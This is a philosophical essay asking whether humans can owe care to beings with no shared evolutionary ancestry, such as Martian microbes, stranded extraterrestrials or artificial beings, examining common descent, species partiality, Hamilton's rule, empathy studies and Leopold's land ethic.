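# Can we owe care to beings with whom we share no evolutionary history?

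## What is being asked, and which beings would be unrelated to us?

An obligation of care is a duty to attend to a being's needs and help meet them, which goes beyond a duty not to harm it. Most people recognise such obligations towards their children, their parents and often their animals, and they usually explain them by pointing to a tie, such as "she is my daughter" or "that dog has lived with us for ten years". Some moral theories accept these explanations and hold that obligations arise from ties, which can be as narrow as parenthood or as wide as the common ancestry of all animals. On such theories, it is unclear what humans would owe a being that shares no ancestor with them and has no history of living near them.

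### Standing, care and priority

The question is difficult partly because people treat several separate questions as one. A being has moral standing when it counts morally for its own sake. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2022) illustrates this by comparing a painting with a person. Someone may have a duty not to destroy a painting, but only for the sake of the people who care about it, whereas the duty not to destroy a person also holds for that person's own sake.

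Whether anyone must look after the being is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* distinguishes the reason to aid a being from the presumption against killing it, experimenting on it or making it suffer. The reason to aid is weaker, more considerations can override it, and only some philosophers count it as part of moral status. One possible form of lesser status consists only of a presumption against interference. Someone who killed a being with that status for fun would wrong it, but someone who declined to feed it would not.

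Another question is whether people may give their own priority over the being. A special obligation is a duty that someone owes only to certain beings, because of a relation to them. In the encyclopedia's example, a parent has two reasons not to kill his child. The child's status gives a reason to every moral agent, even an "intelligent Martian", and being the parent gives him a second. It might be worse for him to kill his own child than a stranger's, but the two children don't differ in moral status. So even if we owe a being less than we owe our family, it doesn't follow that the being has lower moral status. Someone who says "It isn't one of ours, so we owe it nothing" is treating a reason to give the being lower priority as a reason to deny it moral status. The argument "It can suffer, so we must take care of it" may also need a further premise to get from the being's moral status to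 a duty of care.

### Features and relations

On a property-based account, what people owe a being depends on its own features. Peter Singer, for example, holds that the capacity to suffer is enough to make a being's interests count. On a relational account, some or all of what people owe a being depends on their relations to it. In Robert Nozick's version, belonging to the same species makes humans fellow members of a community, and that fellowship gives them special reasons to respect one another.

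Jeff McMahan objects that, on theories like Nozick's, a visiting Martian would have no reason not to kill a human infant, because the Martian stands in no species relation to it. Few people will accept that. But if the infant has a claim on the Martian without any fellowship between them, it is hard to see why a Martian in trouble would have no claim on humans. The relational theorist can retreat to saying that fellowship was meant to explain only special obligations. That is reasonable, but moral standing then needs another explanation.

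Many philosophers combine the two kinds of account. Bonnie Steinbock holds that being someone's child raises a moral status that a being can already have through consciousness. Sebo describes pluralist views on which people have one set of duties to individuals with whom they have particular relationships and another set to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* sets out a more exact proposal, that relationships strengthen reasons people already have. On this view, people have the same reason to rescue a drowning friend as a drowning stranger, that each will otherwise die, and friendship makes that reason stronger. If this is right, people would also have this reason to rescue a being with no ties to anyone, though no relationship would strengthen it. The being's lack of ties would affect how much people owe it, but wouldn't settle whether they owe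 it anything.

### Why everything alive on Earth is kin

Every known living thing on Earth is related to humans. Bacteria, oak trees and people all store hereditary information in DNA and use very nearly the same code to build proteins from it. In this code, each group of three chemical letters stands for a particular amino acid or for a stop. Biologists infer from so detailed a match that the code was inherited from a common ancestor, since two separate origins of life are very unlikely to have produced the same code by chance.

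How close the kinship is varies enormously. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who dives with octopuses and cuttlefish, pictures the living animals as sitting across the top of a tree in FSG Work in Progress' *Two Meetings and a Departure*, an excerpt from his book *Other Minds*. For any two of them one can trace the lines of descent downwards until they meet, and the animal at the meeting point is their most recent common ancestor. For humans and chimpanzees it lived about six million years ago. For mammals and birds it was a lizard-like animal of some 320 million years ago. For humans and octopuses the lines run down about 600 million years, to something like a small flattened worm, perhaps only millimetres long, with a simple nervous system. (The date is rough: Harvard Gazette's *Thinking like an octopus* (2010) gives 500 to 600 million years.)

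Large brains and complex behaviour evolved later, and separately, on each side of that split. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks that if people can make contact with an octopus as a sentient being, it is "because evolution built minds twice over", not because of kinship. He also says the octopus is probably the closest humans will come to meeting an intelligent alien. But a real alien, he told Quartz in *An octopus is the closest thing to an alien here on earth*, would have "no common ancestry with us at all". The octopus has a strange mind, but it is a distant relative of ours. If descent by itself grounded a duty, we would owe that duty to octopuses, and also to beetles and bacteria.

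Strictly unrelated beings are therefore of two sorts. The first is life from a second genesis, an origin of life independent of the one from which all known life on Earth descends. Life on another planet would not necessarily qualify, because rocks knocked off one planet can land on another and might carry microbes with them, so life on Mars could turn out to be related to us. The second is things that somebody made and that have no ancestors, such as robots and computer programs. Selectively bred dogs, and chimeras with genes from several species, owe their form to human design, but they are still related to us because their genes come from existing lineages.

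### Three cases, and how a property-based account handles them

Three imagined beings illustrate different parts of the problem. The first is a microbe on Mars, descended from a separate origin of life, that thrives in some conditions and dies in others but shows no sign of a mind. The second is an intelligent extraterrestrial, stranded on Earth and in need of help, whose kind no human has met before. The third is a newly made artificial being whose makers cannot tell whether it has interests, and so whether anything can go well or badly for it.

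The extraterrestrial is the easiest case for a property-based account. In Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017), Singer describes asking his students whether scientists could permissibly have killed and dissected E.T., the homesick visitor left behind by his expedition in Steven Spielberg's film, given how interesting the results would be. The students unanimously say no. Singer's own explanation is that the badness of pain and suffering depends only on their intensity and duration, not on the sufferer's species or planet of origin. A theory that ties moral standing to rationality would also include E.T., but 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Considerability* (2022) points out that such a theory leaves out human infants.

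The students' verdict is only about killing, so someone could agree with it and still refuse to help E.T. Singer goes further. He holds that people must avoid harming any other conscious being and must also make its life go as well as possible, so far as their power and a reasonable use of their resources allow. This is an obligation of care, and it requires no prior relation. A utilitarian like Singer can move easily from not harming to helping, because on that view preventing suffering matters as much as not causing it. Philosophers who distinguish a duty to aid from a duty not to interfere would want a further argument, which Singer does not give in the essay.

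Even if everyone has such a duty, circumstances can make it fall to one person to act on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on special obligations, a man at a bar knows that the woman on the next stool has poison in her drink. He must warn her because she is a person; his seat and his knowledge only put him in a position to do so. Anyone else on that stool with the same knowledge would have had to warn her too. Whoever finds the stranded extraterrestrial could be in much the same position.

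It is hard to tell whether the artificial being is sentient. People recognise pain in other animals by analogy, from nervous systems and behaviour like their own. Singer notes that common evolutionary origin strengthens this inference, since mechanisms that two animals share probably work in similar ways. Sebo reasons similarly about nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons. He gives them a low but non-zero chance of sentience partly because they share an evolutionary history with other animals who might be sentient. So even on a property-based account, shared descent can matter as evidence of what a being is like, and we lack that evidence for an unrelated being. Singer would use behavioural tests, as researchers do with octopuses, and where there are reasonable grounds to think the being may suffer, he would give its suffering equal consideration "with a discount for uncertainty".

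One way to apply the discount is to multiply the probability that a being is sentient by the amount of experience it would have if it were. Sebo lists this among the options without settling on it. If the artificial being had a one in ten chance of sentience, its possible suffering would count a tenth as much as the same suffering in a creature whose sentience nobody doubts. Sebo himself suggests considering every being with at least a non-negligible chance of mattering, and giving priority to those more likely to matter. He accepts that we can make mistakes in both directions, but thinks it worse to treat someone as an object than to treat an object as someone. Neither approach includes a way to estimate the probability of sentience, and any estimate will be rough for a being with no relatives to compare it with.

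Property-based accounts disagree about the microbe. If sentience is necessary for standing, the microbe almost certainly has none, and people would have reason to protect it only for the sake of others, such as scientists. If life is enough, the microbe has standing because it has biological needs. Nautilus' *Extraterrestrials Are People Too* reports a proposal of this second kind, which would recognise in advance that all forms of life in the cosmos have a right to exist, and which has more to do with hidden microbes than with creatures like E.T. Sebo's position is in between. He believes that only sentient beings have standing, but he is not certain, so he would have people consider their effects on all living things and try to harm them less, other things being equal. His later book *The Moral Circle* (2025) extends the circle to insects, AI systems and even microbes. Trying to harm microbes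 less is still restraint, which is much less than looking after them.

On each of these views, people owe a Martian microbe whatever they owe an earthly one with the same features. None of them includes originism, the view that a separate origin by itself changes what people owe a living thing.

### What relations might add

A property-based account already supports considerable care for the stranded visitor, so a relational ground has to add something. It might show why particular people must do more than any bystander would have to, or it might support care for a being whose own features earn it little. There are seven candidates for such a ground. Common descent might give relatives a reason to care for one another, however distant they are. Co-evolution, in which two lineages shape each other by natural selection over many generations, might give their members a reason to care for one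 another even when their common ancestor is remote. Long familiarity with a kind of being teaches people how it lives, what harms it and how it responds, and perhaps makes them responsible for using that knowledge. Some philosophers think that obligation begins in caring relations, where one party attends to another's needs and the other responds. People also make kin by adoption, marriage, naming, ceremony or a shared life, and those who become kin in this way may owe each other what relatives owe. Someone who creates a needy being, or causes it to depend on others, may be responsible for its needs. Social practice is the most radical candidate, since *The Moral Standing of Machines* (Coeckelbergh 2013) treats moral standing itself as a matter of relations and of how people come to ascribe it.

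We can ask whether each of these grounds a duty or only explains a feeling. Breeders have given companion animals large eyes because people find them cute. This explains some of the tenderness people feel towards these animals, but it doesn't show that small-eyed animals deserve less. Sebo warns that intuitions about moral standing may reflect several factors at once and favour whatever traits humans happen to have, so a strong feeling for one's own kind is weak evidence that kind matters morally.

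Rationality lost credibility as a basis for moral standing when people noticed that it excludes infants. A relation, such as shared evolutionary history, can fail in the same way if it excludes a being that plainly has a claim.

Can the basis for owing care apply at a first meeting? The stranded extraterrestrial needs help on the night it arrives, before anyone has known it, named it or lived with it. A tie that takes years to form would come too late to give anyone a reason to help that night, though it might matter a great deal to how the visitor fares afterwards.

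## Does common descent give us a reason to care?

People often defend putting humans first by comparing humanity to a family. All humans descend from common ancestors, and a brother's claim on his sister seems to come partly from their having the same parents. If shared ancestry creates obligations within families, it might create weaker ones among all humans, still weaker ones towards other animals, and none towards life that originated separately from ours.

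### The genealogical argument

In *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism*, the philosopher Josh Mund (2019) builds the best version of this argument that he can and then rejects it. Its first premise is that family members have stronger reasons to help one another, and to avoid harming one another, than strangers do, and that common descent explains part of the difference. Every living human also shares a more recent ancestor with every other living human than with any living animal. The supposed conclusion is that descent gives every human a substantial reason to help every other human, and a much weaker reason, or none, to help an animal.

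The argument from common descent has one clear advantage over those that rest on rationality or language. Those theories leave out infants and give some humans with severe cognitive disabilities no more protection than they give some animals, which philosophers call the problem of marginal cases. An appeal to descent avoids this problem because a woman with a severe disability has the same ancestors as her sisters.

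The argument concerns only reasons that come from descent, so a being it leaves out might still have a claim to our care on other grounds. And descent might give us a reason not to harm our relatives without giving us a reason to care for them.

Mund measures closeness by genealogical distance, the number of generations that separate two individuals through their most recent common ancestor. Siblings are two generations apart, one up to a parent and one down. First cousins are four apart, through a grandparent. One old estimate is that the most distantly related people alive are fiftieth cousins, which would put them 102 generations apart.

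Distance could affect our reasons to help in two ways. On the proportional version, the reason to help weakens as the distance grows. On the cut-off version, we have an equally strong reason to help everyone within a certain distance and no such reason to help anyone beyond it. Mund puts the cut-off somewhere between the distance separating the two most distantly related living humans and the distance separating the most closely related human and animal.

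The table shows results for some cases. Its figures for the proportional version use the simplest formula, one divided by the distance. The animal distances are rough estimates, based on generations of 25 years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees and five years since our common ancestor with birds.

| Being | Genealogical distance | Proportional version | Cut-off version |
|---|---|---|---|
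| Sibling | 2 | 0.5 | Full reason |
| First cousin | 4 | 0.25 | Full reason |
| Seventh cousin | 16 | 0.06 | Full reason |
| Most distant living human | 102 | 0.01 | Full reason |
| Chimpanzee | About 480,000 | 0.000002 | None |
| Parrot | Over 100 million | Under 0.00000001 | None |
| Being with no common ancestor | No path between them | 0 | None |

On the proportional version, a chimpanzee gives us a stronger reason to care than a parrot does, and both give us a stronger reason than an extraterrestrial does. But even the chimpanzee gives us a reason so weak that its advantage over the extraterrestrial hardly matters. The ranking is also odd, because common descent would give us a reason to help a bacterium but none to help a stranded extraterrestrial.

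The formula also leaves the most distant humans with a fiftieth of a sibling's claim, which is hardly a substantial reason to care. A defender could choose a formula that declines more slowly, such as one divided by the number of digits in the distance. Then the most distant human has a third of a sibling's claim, but a chimpanzee has a sixth and a parrot a ninth, so most of the gap between humans and animals disappears. It is hard to find a smooth curve that gives all humans a strong claim and all animals a weak one without designing it for that purpose.

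The cut-off version creates the gap by stipulation. It treats the chimpanzee like the extraterrestrial, so our kinship with other animals gives us no reason to care for them. It also makes obligations depend on population history. If groups of humans lived apart for long enough, they would pass the cut-off and lose this reason to help one another, while a new species that had just split from ours would still be within it.

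Anyone who traces her ancestors back far enough will come to a woman just inside the cut-off whose mother is just outside it. In *An evolutionary argument against exclusively human dignity*, Rainer Ebert (2020) uses a similar case against the traditional moral line between humans and animals. He imagines an Adam who has full moral status and a father who doesn't, and finds it implausible that such a small biological difference could matter so much. A defender of the cut-off can reply that it is vague. This avoids a sharp line between mother and daughter, but it doesn't explain why the vague boundary belongs where it does.

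Biotechnology makes the boundary even harder to draw. Matt Haber and Bryan Benham propose that a genealogical relation to the human lineage is enough for full moral consideration, and that part-human creatures lack this relation. Piotrowska (2012) replies in *Who Are My Parents?* that a part-human creature could have it.

### Seventh cousins, unknown brothers and sperm donors

It is hard to tell from families whether shared descent itself gives us a reason to care, because relatives may have other reasons to care for one another. Parents commit themselves to their children, children may owe something to the parents who raised them, and most relatives know one another well. Mund therefore compares two strangers.

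In Mund's example, a man comes to someone's door and introduces himself as her seventh cousin. They have never met. He is in serious financial trouble through no fault of his own, and a sizeable loan would probably get him out of it. In the other case, the visitor, whom Mund calls Unrelated, needs the same loan but has no ancestors. Scientists made him from nonliving material, at a stage like that of a human infant, and he was put up for adoption by mistake a few days later. Nobody alive, including him, knows how he began. The two men have had much the same life, and each has people who care about him.

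Mund finds it obvious that the reasons to help the two men are equally strong. If so, being a seventh cousin adds nothing, or next to nothing, to the reason to help. He then assumes that reasons from descent never grow stronger as kinship becomes more distant. It follows that descent gives us at most a negligible reason to help anyone more distantly related than a seventh cousin, and since this includes our most distant human relatives, the genealogical argument fails.

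A keen family historian might feel a little more for the cousin, but Mund's conclusion still holds. A more important limit of the example is that Unrelated looks and thinks like any other human and grew up in a human family. His case is good evidence that a lack of ancestors doesn't weaken a claim that someone otherwise has. But we can't infer from it how strong a claim the stranded extraterrestrial has, since it lacks human company and human likeness as well as human ancestors.

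Most people would probably feel differently about a long-lost brother. Mund agrees that someone has substantially more reason to help an unknown brother than to help Unrelated, even though the brothers have no history together. This could mean that descent matters among close relatives but fades out well before seventh cousins, in which case the genealogical argument would still fail.

Mund thinks we can explain the brother's claim without giving descent any weight of its own. People benefit greatly from having a few others who put them first, and the custom of favouring close relatives gives most people such a group. Helping a brother sustains this custom. A custom of slightly favouring distant relatives would probably do much less good, and it would sometimes direct help away from people who needed it more.

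These are guesses about psychology, and Mund accepts that only evidence could settle them. His explanation also works less well when the help is secret. If nobody ever hears that the sister helped her brother, her act does little to keep up a custom, yet his claim on her doesn't seem any weaker.

Mund also considers people who have no close relatives. The custom could include a reason to invite them into one's own close group, so long as this doesn't disrupt the group. That addition doesn't require the newcomer to be human. But the benefits Mund has in mind are those humans get from close company, and an extraterrestrial might have no use for them.

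Adoption shows that a parent's duties don't require close descent, since adoptive parents owe their children what other parents owe theirs. A sperm donor, by contrast, is as close to the child by descent as any father, but few people expect him to care for the child, and in Britain a man who donates through a licensed clinic has no legal duties towards it.

Some philosophers think donor conception wrongs the child. J. David Velleman argued in *Family History* (2005) that people come to know themselves partly by knowing biological relatives who resemble them. He concluded that it is wrong to create a child intending that it won't know these relatives. Sally Haslanger, an adoptive parent, replied in *Family, Ancestry and Self* (2009) that children can form a healthy identity without such contact and can see themselves in people they are not biologically related to. When children are distressed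 by not knowing their biological relatives, she blames much of the distress on a culture that treats the biological family as the only natural one.

Even if Velleman is right, his argument doesn't extend to distant relatives. The child he describes doesn't get to know people who are like it, and family resemblance fades within a few generations. His argument therefore gives nobody a reason to care for an octopus because we share a flatworm ancestor with it. The duty he describes falls on the people who arrange the child's conception, so it may come from what they did rather than from descent.

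### Favouring one's own species

Perhaps the comparison with a family depends on the man at the door being a fellow human, rather than on ancestry. Thomas Scanlon holds that being of human birth is itself a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans. Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, also compares humanity to a family. She holds that a person has a place in human relationships as some mother's child, whatever that person's abilities.

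Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice*, published after his death in 2003, that humans need no justification from outside human life for caring specially about humans. He imagined powerful, benevolent and fair-minded aliens who study us carefully and conclude that it would be best to remove us. Williams thought that a human tempted to agree with them would have lost sight of the more basic question of whose side she is on. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who complains that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and overlooks how arbitrary species membership is. Whoever is right, Williams's aliens are a threat, and loyalty under threat is a poor guide to how humans should treat a single alien who needs their help.

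In *Slandering Speciesism*, Roger Wertheimer tries to explain why the species should be the group that matters. A rule such as "treat others as you would have them treat you" is incomplete until we know who the others are. Wertheimer thinks people have to settle this by asking what they most basically are. He answers that they are human beings, because a person's thought, perception, feelings and social life all depend on her biology. On his view, other humans merit concern because they are the same kind of being as the person deciding how to act, not because they have some admirable quality.

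Wertheimer means only that being human is enough for equal standing. Other beings might have it too, and he points out that people readily imagine such beings, like the cantina customers in *Star Wars*. If we ever dealt with extraterrestrials who could make agreements and take responsibility for them, he thinks we would have to recognise their claims, and probably also those of their members who couldn't. But the adults would have these claims because they could actually make them, which is not much help to a newly arrived visitor who shares no language with anyone.

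Wertheimer's choice of the species is also open to doubt. The person deciding what to do is a human being, but she is also a thinking agent and a creature that feels pain. He puts the biological description first because it explains the rest, but the description that best explains what someone is like may not be the one that matters morally.

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, accepts that close family ties give people special reasons, but denies that species membership is such a tie. It is a purely biological relation, unlike the personal relation of parent and child or membership of a culture, which consists in shared values. Humans with the most severe cognitive impairments belong to our species but share our values no more than animals do. McMahan thinks that being purely biological makes species membership resemble membership of a race. Wertheimer answers that racists go wrong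 by denying consideration to outsiders, which a speciesist in his sense needn't do. That is a fair defence against the charge of racism, but it leaves open what we owe to outsiders.

McMahan also considers whether favouring our own species does good in practice, as people often say of loyalty to a nation. It may lead people to take better care of the most vulnerable humans. He thinks it does more harm than good, because it also makes people treat animals' interests as unimportant, and far more animals suffer from this than impaired humans benefit. Nobody has measured the two effects, but the number of animals on farms makes his judgement plausible.

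McMahan allows that Martians, who have no special relation to humans, might still have an indirect reason to spare a severely impaired human, out of respect for the humans who care about her. People have a similar reason not to hurt a neighbour's pet. If we reverse the example, an extraterrestrial stranded on Earth lacks even this protection, because nobody here is specially related to it.

François Jaquet, in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, objects to every attempt to justify species partiality by another feature that usually accompanies species. He holds that a feature can justify treating beings differently only on the basis of that same feature. So if genealogical distance matters, it justifies favouring closer relatives, and we would have to favour siblings over seventh cousins and chimpanzees over dogs.

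People don't seem to base their concern for other species on common descent. Paruzel-Czachura et al. (2024) gave children and adults dilemmas about preventing harm and handing out snacks. Both groups favored humans over chimpanzees more strongly than they favored humans over dogs, although chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives. This is evidence against the idea that we favor our own species out of respect for descent, though people's choices don't prove what they ought to do.

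### Hamilton's rule

Evolutionary theory explains why people favour close relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene that makes an animal help another at a cost to itself. The condition is rB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene because both animals inherited it from a recent common ancestor.

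Relatedness (r) falls with genealogical distance. A parent has a one in two chance of passing on a given copy of a gene to a child, so each parent-child link between two relatives halves the chance that they share it. Full siblings are connected by two links through each parent, so r is 2 × 1/4, or 1/2. First cousins are connected by four links through each of two shared grandparents, so r is 2 × 1/16, or 1/8.

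Suppose that a helper has one fewer offspring as a result of helping. Selection then favours helping a full sibling if the sibling gains more than two offspring, and a first cousin if the cousin gains more than eight. Seventh cousins are sixteen parent-child links apart. If they descend from the same couple, their relatedness, r, is 1/32,768, and the cousin would have to gain more than 32,768 offspring.

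Relatedness, the r in Hamilton's rule, is no higher for a chimpanzee than for a Martian microbe, even though chimpanzee DNA is very similar to ours. It measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the gene for helping than an average member of the population, and overall similarity between species doesn't affect this. A chimpanzee also adds no children to the human population, so helping one can't spread a human gene unless the helper or her relatives get something in return.

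Hamilton's rule would be a bad account of duty. It also applies to bees and ground squirrels, which have no duties. A mother's relatedness to her child is 1/2, so selection favours a sacrifice by her only if the child gains more than twice what she loses. Nobody thinks that she may let the child go hungry whenever the gain is smaller. Her relatedness to a child adopted from another family is close to zero, so the rule would favour almost no sacrifice for that child. And because the rule counts only offspring, it gives no value to relieving the pain of a childless sister who is too old to have children, unless she helps to raise her relatives' children.

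Hamilton's rule may help explain why the long-lost brother's claim feels so strong. This is some reason to be cautious about the feeling, but only a limited one, because evolution also explains why parents love their children, and it doesn't follow that parents owe them nothing.

### Do people respond to descent or to likeness?

People feel more for a monkey than for a fish, but kin selection can't explain this, since the coefficient of relatedness (r) between humans and either animal is effectively zero. In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) measured how closely such feelings correspond to a species' evolutionary distance from humans.

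The researchers used four photographs of each of 52 species visible to the naked eye: 47 animals (including humans), four plants and a fungus. They left out domestic animals because breeders may have shaped them to suit human tastes. Each participant saw 22 random pairs of photographs online, with no information about the species. To test empathy, the researchers asked some participants to pick the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand. To test compassion, they asked others to pick the one whose life they would save first if both were in danger. Of the 3,509 people who took part, the researchers analysed the answers of 2,347, after excluding minors, people of non-European nationality, and those who answered incompletely or inconsistently.

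Empathy fell steadily as the time since the common ancestor with humans increased. The highest-scoring species won 91 per cent of its pairings and the lowest 12 per cent. The scores stopped falling beyond about 611 million years, give or take nearly 100 million. Compassion scores showed a similar decline, from 79 per cent to 8, and correlated strongly with empathy scores (0.87). Participants were much readier to save an oak, and much less ready to save a tick, than their empathy with each would suggest.

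The participants saw only photographs, so any response to kinship had to come through visible features. Miralles and colleagues think that people react to features that remind them of humans, and that close relatives have more of these. Sea squirts and starfish, which have lost such features, support this explanation. They are closer to us by descent than insects are, but they have no obvious head or face, and participants felt as little empathy with them as with organisms far more distant from us.

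Later work also fits this explanation. Miralles and his colleagues repeated the test with 202 autistic adults in 2022 and again found that empathy fell with evolutionary distance. The exception was humans, whom these participants rated about as low as cold-blooded vertebrates. Since the participants are human themselves, the low score must come from something other than evolutionary distance, such as how easily they read human faces.

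Dollion, Miralles and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of phylogenetic proximity on children’s empathy towards other species*, then tested 308 children, aged 5 to 12 according to the paper's abstract and 8 to 12 according to its text. They used 35 species, almost all of them vertebrates. Empathy again fell with evolutionary distance, but less steeply than in adults, and more steeply in older children than in younger ones. So age, and perhaps learning, affects how strongly people favour closely related species. These studies share authors and photographs with the original, so they are not independent replications. We also can't tell from them whether people outside Europe would respond the same way.

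If people's concern depends on likeness, distant relatives that behave in familiar ways should attract it. Ragusa's (2025) review, *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, gives octopuses and parrots as examples. Octopuses solve problems and seem to play, parrots are sociable and learn sounds from one another, and both attract more concern than their evolutionary distance from us would predict. Many people dislike bats and rats, though both are mammals like us.

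An unrelated being could also have these features. Spielberg gave E.T. large eyes and an expressive face, and audiences wept for him even though he shared no ancestry with them. The Martian microbe would get no such sympathy, and neither would an intelligent extraterrestrial that looked like a sea squirt. Yet that extraterrestrial could need help as badly as E.T., which is a good reason not to let likeness decide what we owe.

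Within families, descent seems to matter mostly as a stand-in for closeness. It is easy to see why a brother we grew up with has a claim to our care, and an adopted brother has the same claim. Only the case of a brother we never knew suggests that descent matters in itself, and the reason it supports runs out within a few generations. Some philosophers still give weight to our kinship with the rest of life. In *Rediscovering Kin*, DiMaggio (2024) argues that recognising this kinship should change both animal and environmental ethics. But the values she draws from it are connectedness, interdependence and reciprocity, and two species can depend closely on each other even if their last common ancestor lived a billion years ago.

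## Does having evolved together give us a reason to care?

Figs and the tiny wasps that pollinate them last shared an ancestor well over a billion years ago, but they have shaped each other's bodies since figs appeared, and most figs can't set seed without their wasps. Humans also have ties that don't depend on close descent, to the crops and animals they live on and to the soils and forests that keep those alive. Some environmental philosophers think these ties give people duties towards the rest of nature, and the best-known version of this view is Aldo Leopold's land ethic.

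### From parental affection to the land

Leopold, an American forester and wildlife manager, sketched the land ethic in *A Sand County Almanac*, published in 1949, a year after his death. He called the interdependent plants, animals, soils and waters of a place the biotic community. In his summary, an action is right if it helps keep that community whole, stable and beautiful, and wrong if it does the opposite. Leopold offered little argument for this rule. In *The land ethic*, the philosopher J. Baird Callicott supplies an argument that he believes Leopold took from Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871).

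Darwin had to explain how morality could evolve, since natural selection seems to favour animals that put themselves first. His explanation begins with parental affection, which spreads because young animals are more likely to survive if their parents feel it. If some of this affection extends to siblings and cousins, the relatives stay together, and they can find food and fight off predators better than they could alone. Humans also have enough language and imagination to name the acts that break groups up, such as murder and treachery, and to forbid them. Larger and better organised groups then outcompeted smaller ones. As clans merged into tribes and tribes into nations, people extended their sympathies and rules to the new members. Darwin thought that once someone sympathises with fellow citizens he has never met, only "an artificial barrier" stops him from sympathising with people everywhere.

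Leopold added an idea from ecology, where the zoologist Charles Elton had described the plants and animals of a place as a community whose members feed on one another. Callicott reasons that people who learn to see nature this way will feel some of the loyalty towards it that they feel towards a family or a country. Darwin, like David Hume before him, thought that morality rests on such feelings, so this loyalty would bring new duties.

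The land ethic's duties are mainly to the biotic community as a whole. In nature, as Callicott puts it, energy passes "from stomach to stomach", so one member lives by another's death and killing a fellow member isn't wrong in itself. Conservationists who wipe out feral animals to save an endangered plant are following the land ethic. Callicott thinks people can kill respectfully, and gives traditional American Indian hunting as a model. But this sort of respect doesn't amount to an obligation of care. A starving deer's membership in the biotic community doesn't oblige anyone to feed it, and if there are too many deer, feeding it might be wrong.

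Critics worried about what this reasoning implies for people, since there are far more humans than is good for the biotic community. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called the land ethic "environmental fascism". Callicott replied that Leopold meant to add to our existing duties, not replace them. He argued that members of the biotic community must still respect human rights, just as someone who becomes a citizen of a republic still has duties to their family.

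Callicott offers two rules for cases where these duties conflict. Duties that come from older and closer communities take priority, so a mother may usually put her own children before other people's. But duties based on stronger interests take priority over duties based on weaker ones, and this second rule can override the first. A mother shouldn't give her children luxuries while other children in the town lack food. Callicott applies the rules to loggers in the Pacific Northwest, whose jobs threatened the old forests and the spotted owl. The loggers belong to a closer community, but they would lose only a livelihood they could replace, while the owl would go extinct. If the choice were between the trees and the loggers' lives, he would save the loggers.

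### Kinship or interdependence?

Callicott says that two facts add a land ethic to ordinary human morality, "evolutionary kinship and biotic community membership". They usually go together on Earth, which makes it hard to see how much each contributes. But Leopold counts soils and waters as members of the biotic community even though they have no ancestors, so kinship can't be necessary for membership. Kinship doesn't settle conflicts between members either. Feral goats are much more closely related to us than any plant is, but where goats threaten a rare plant, the land ethic favours the plant.

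Even in Darwin's account, kinship matters mostly at the start. Affection begins within families but spreads to people who live and work together, whether or not they are close relatives. Darwin also observed that social animals extend their sympathy "only to those of the same association", not to their whole species.

We can separate kinship from interdependence by imagining two microbes. One lives on Mars and descends from a microbe that a meteorite carried there from Earth long ago. It is distantly related to us but has no part in the life of any place on Earth. The other descends from a separate origin of life that nobody has noticed, so it is unrelated to us. It lives in European soil, where the roots of oak trees depend on it, and it plainly belongs to the biotic community. If Callicott's argument gives either microbe a claim to our care, it is the one in the soil. So the argument rests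 on interdependence, and kinship at most makes it easier for people to accept.

Species can also depend on each other without having evolved together. European colonists brought honeybees to North America in the seventeenth century. The bees had not evolved with most of the continent's plants, but American farmers now depend on them to pollinate almonds and apples. Conservationists often have good reason to prefer species that evolved in a place, because newcomers can drive others to extinction, but this is a reason to consider a newcomer's effects. A newcomer that fitted in well would belong to the community as much as the honeybee does.

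Millstein, in *Re-examining the Darwinian Basis for Aldo Leopold’s Land Ethic*, reaches a similar view by asking what Leopold had read. Callicott's evidence that Leopold drew on the *Descent* is a passage in which Leopold calls an ethic a limit on freedom of action "in the struggle for existence". Millstein points out that this phrase is the title of a chapter in Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and that the chapter is largely about how organisms depend on one another. One of Darwin's examples is mistletoe, which depends on the trees it grows on and on the birds that spread its seeds. Darwin also compared two similar pieces of land, one of which someone had planted with Scotch firs and fenced to keep out cattle. The planted land had twelve more plant species and six more bird species.

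Millstein finds no citation of the *Descent* in Leopold, who also never mentions moral sentiments, Hume or Adam Smith. He writes that a land ethic develops through "an intellectual as well as an emotional process", and that the intellectual part grows as ethics widens from individuals to communities. Millstein concludes that Leopold based the land ethic on recognising that we belong to an interdependent community, and that he was describing cultural change rather than the biological evolution of feelings. Her reading fits the texts better than Callicott's, though Callicott can still make his argument even if Leopold never had it in mind.

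The philosopher Wayne Ouderkirk, whom Millstein quotes, accepts that humans depend on ecosystems but doubts that ecosystems depend on humans. If he is right, her version has a problem, because the relation isn't mutual and advice to treat nature as a community is really advice to look after ourselves. Millstein answers that corn, sheep and fertilised soil depend on people, as do the rats and pigeons that flourish in cities. She adds that human actions now affect nearly every species, so most species depend on us. This is a very wide sense of dependence. A bird depends on a man with a gun in the sense that he can decide whether it lives, but that hardly makes them members of one community. Millstein leaves open whether interdependence can give a community moral standing, and offers friendship and kinship as precedents for thinking that relations can matter morally.

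### From feelings to duties

Darwin explained how people came to have certain feelings, but saying that they ought to act on those feelings is a further claim. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science, raises this objection to Callicott as a dilemma. If people's feelings about nature differ, nothing in his theory shows whose feelings are right. He could say that natural selection has given everyone much the same feelings, but then his theory describes how people feel and no longer tells them what to do.

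In an essay in *In Defense of the Land Ethic*, Callicott (1989) addresses this gap between "is" and "ought" with the example of a parent who tells a teenage daughter that she ought not to smoke because smoking damages health. To get from that fact to a duty, the advice relies on an unstated premise, that the daughter cares about her health. Callicott treats the land ethic in the same way. Ecology shows that we belong to a biotic community, we care about the communities we belong to, and so we ought not to wreck this one.

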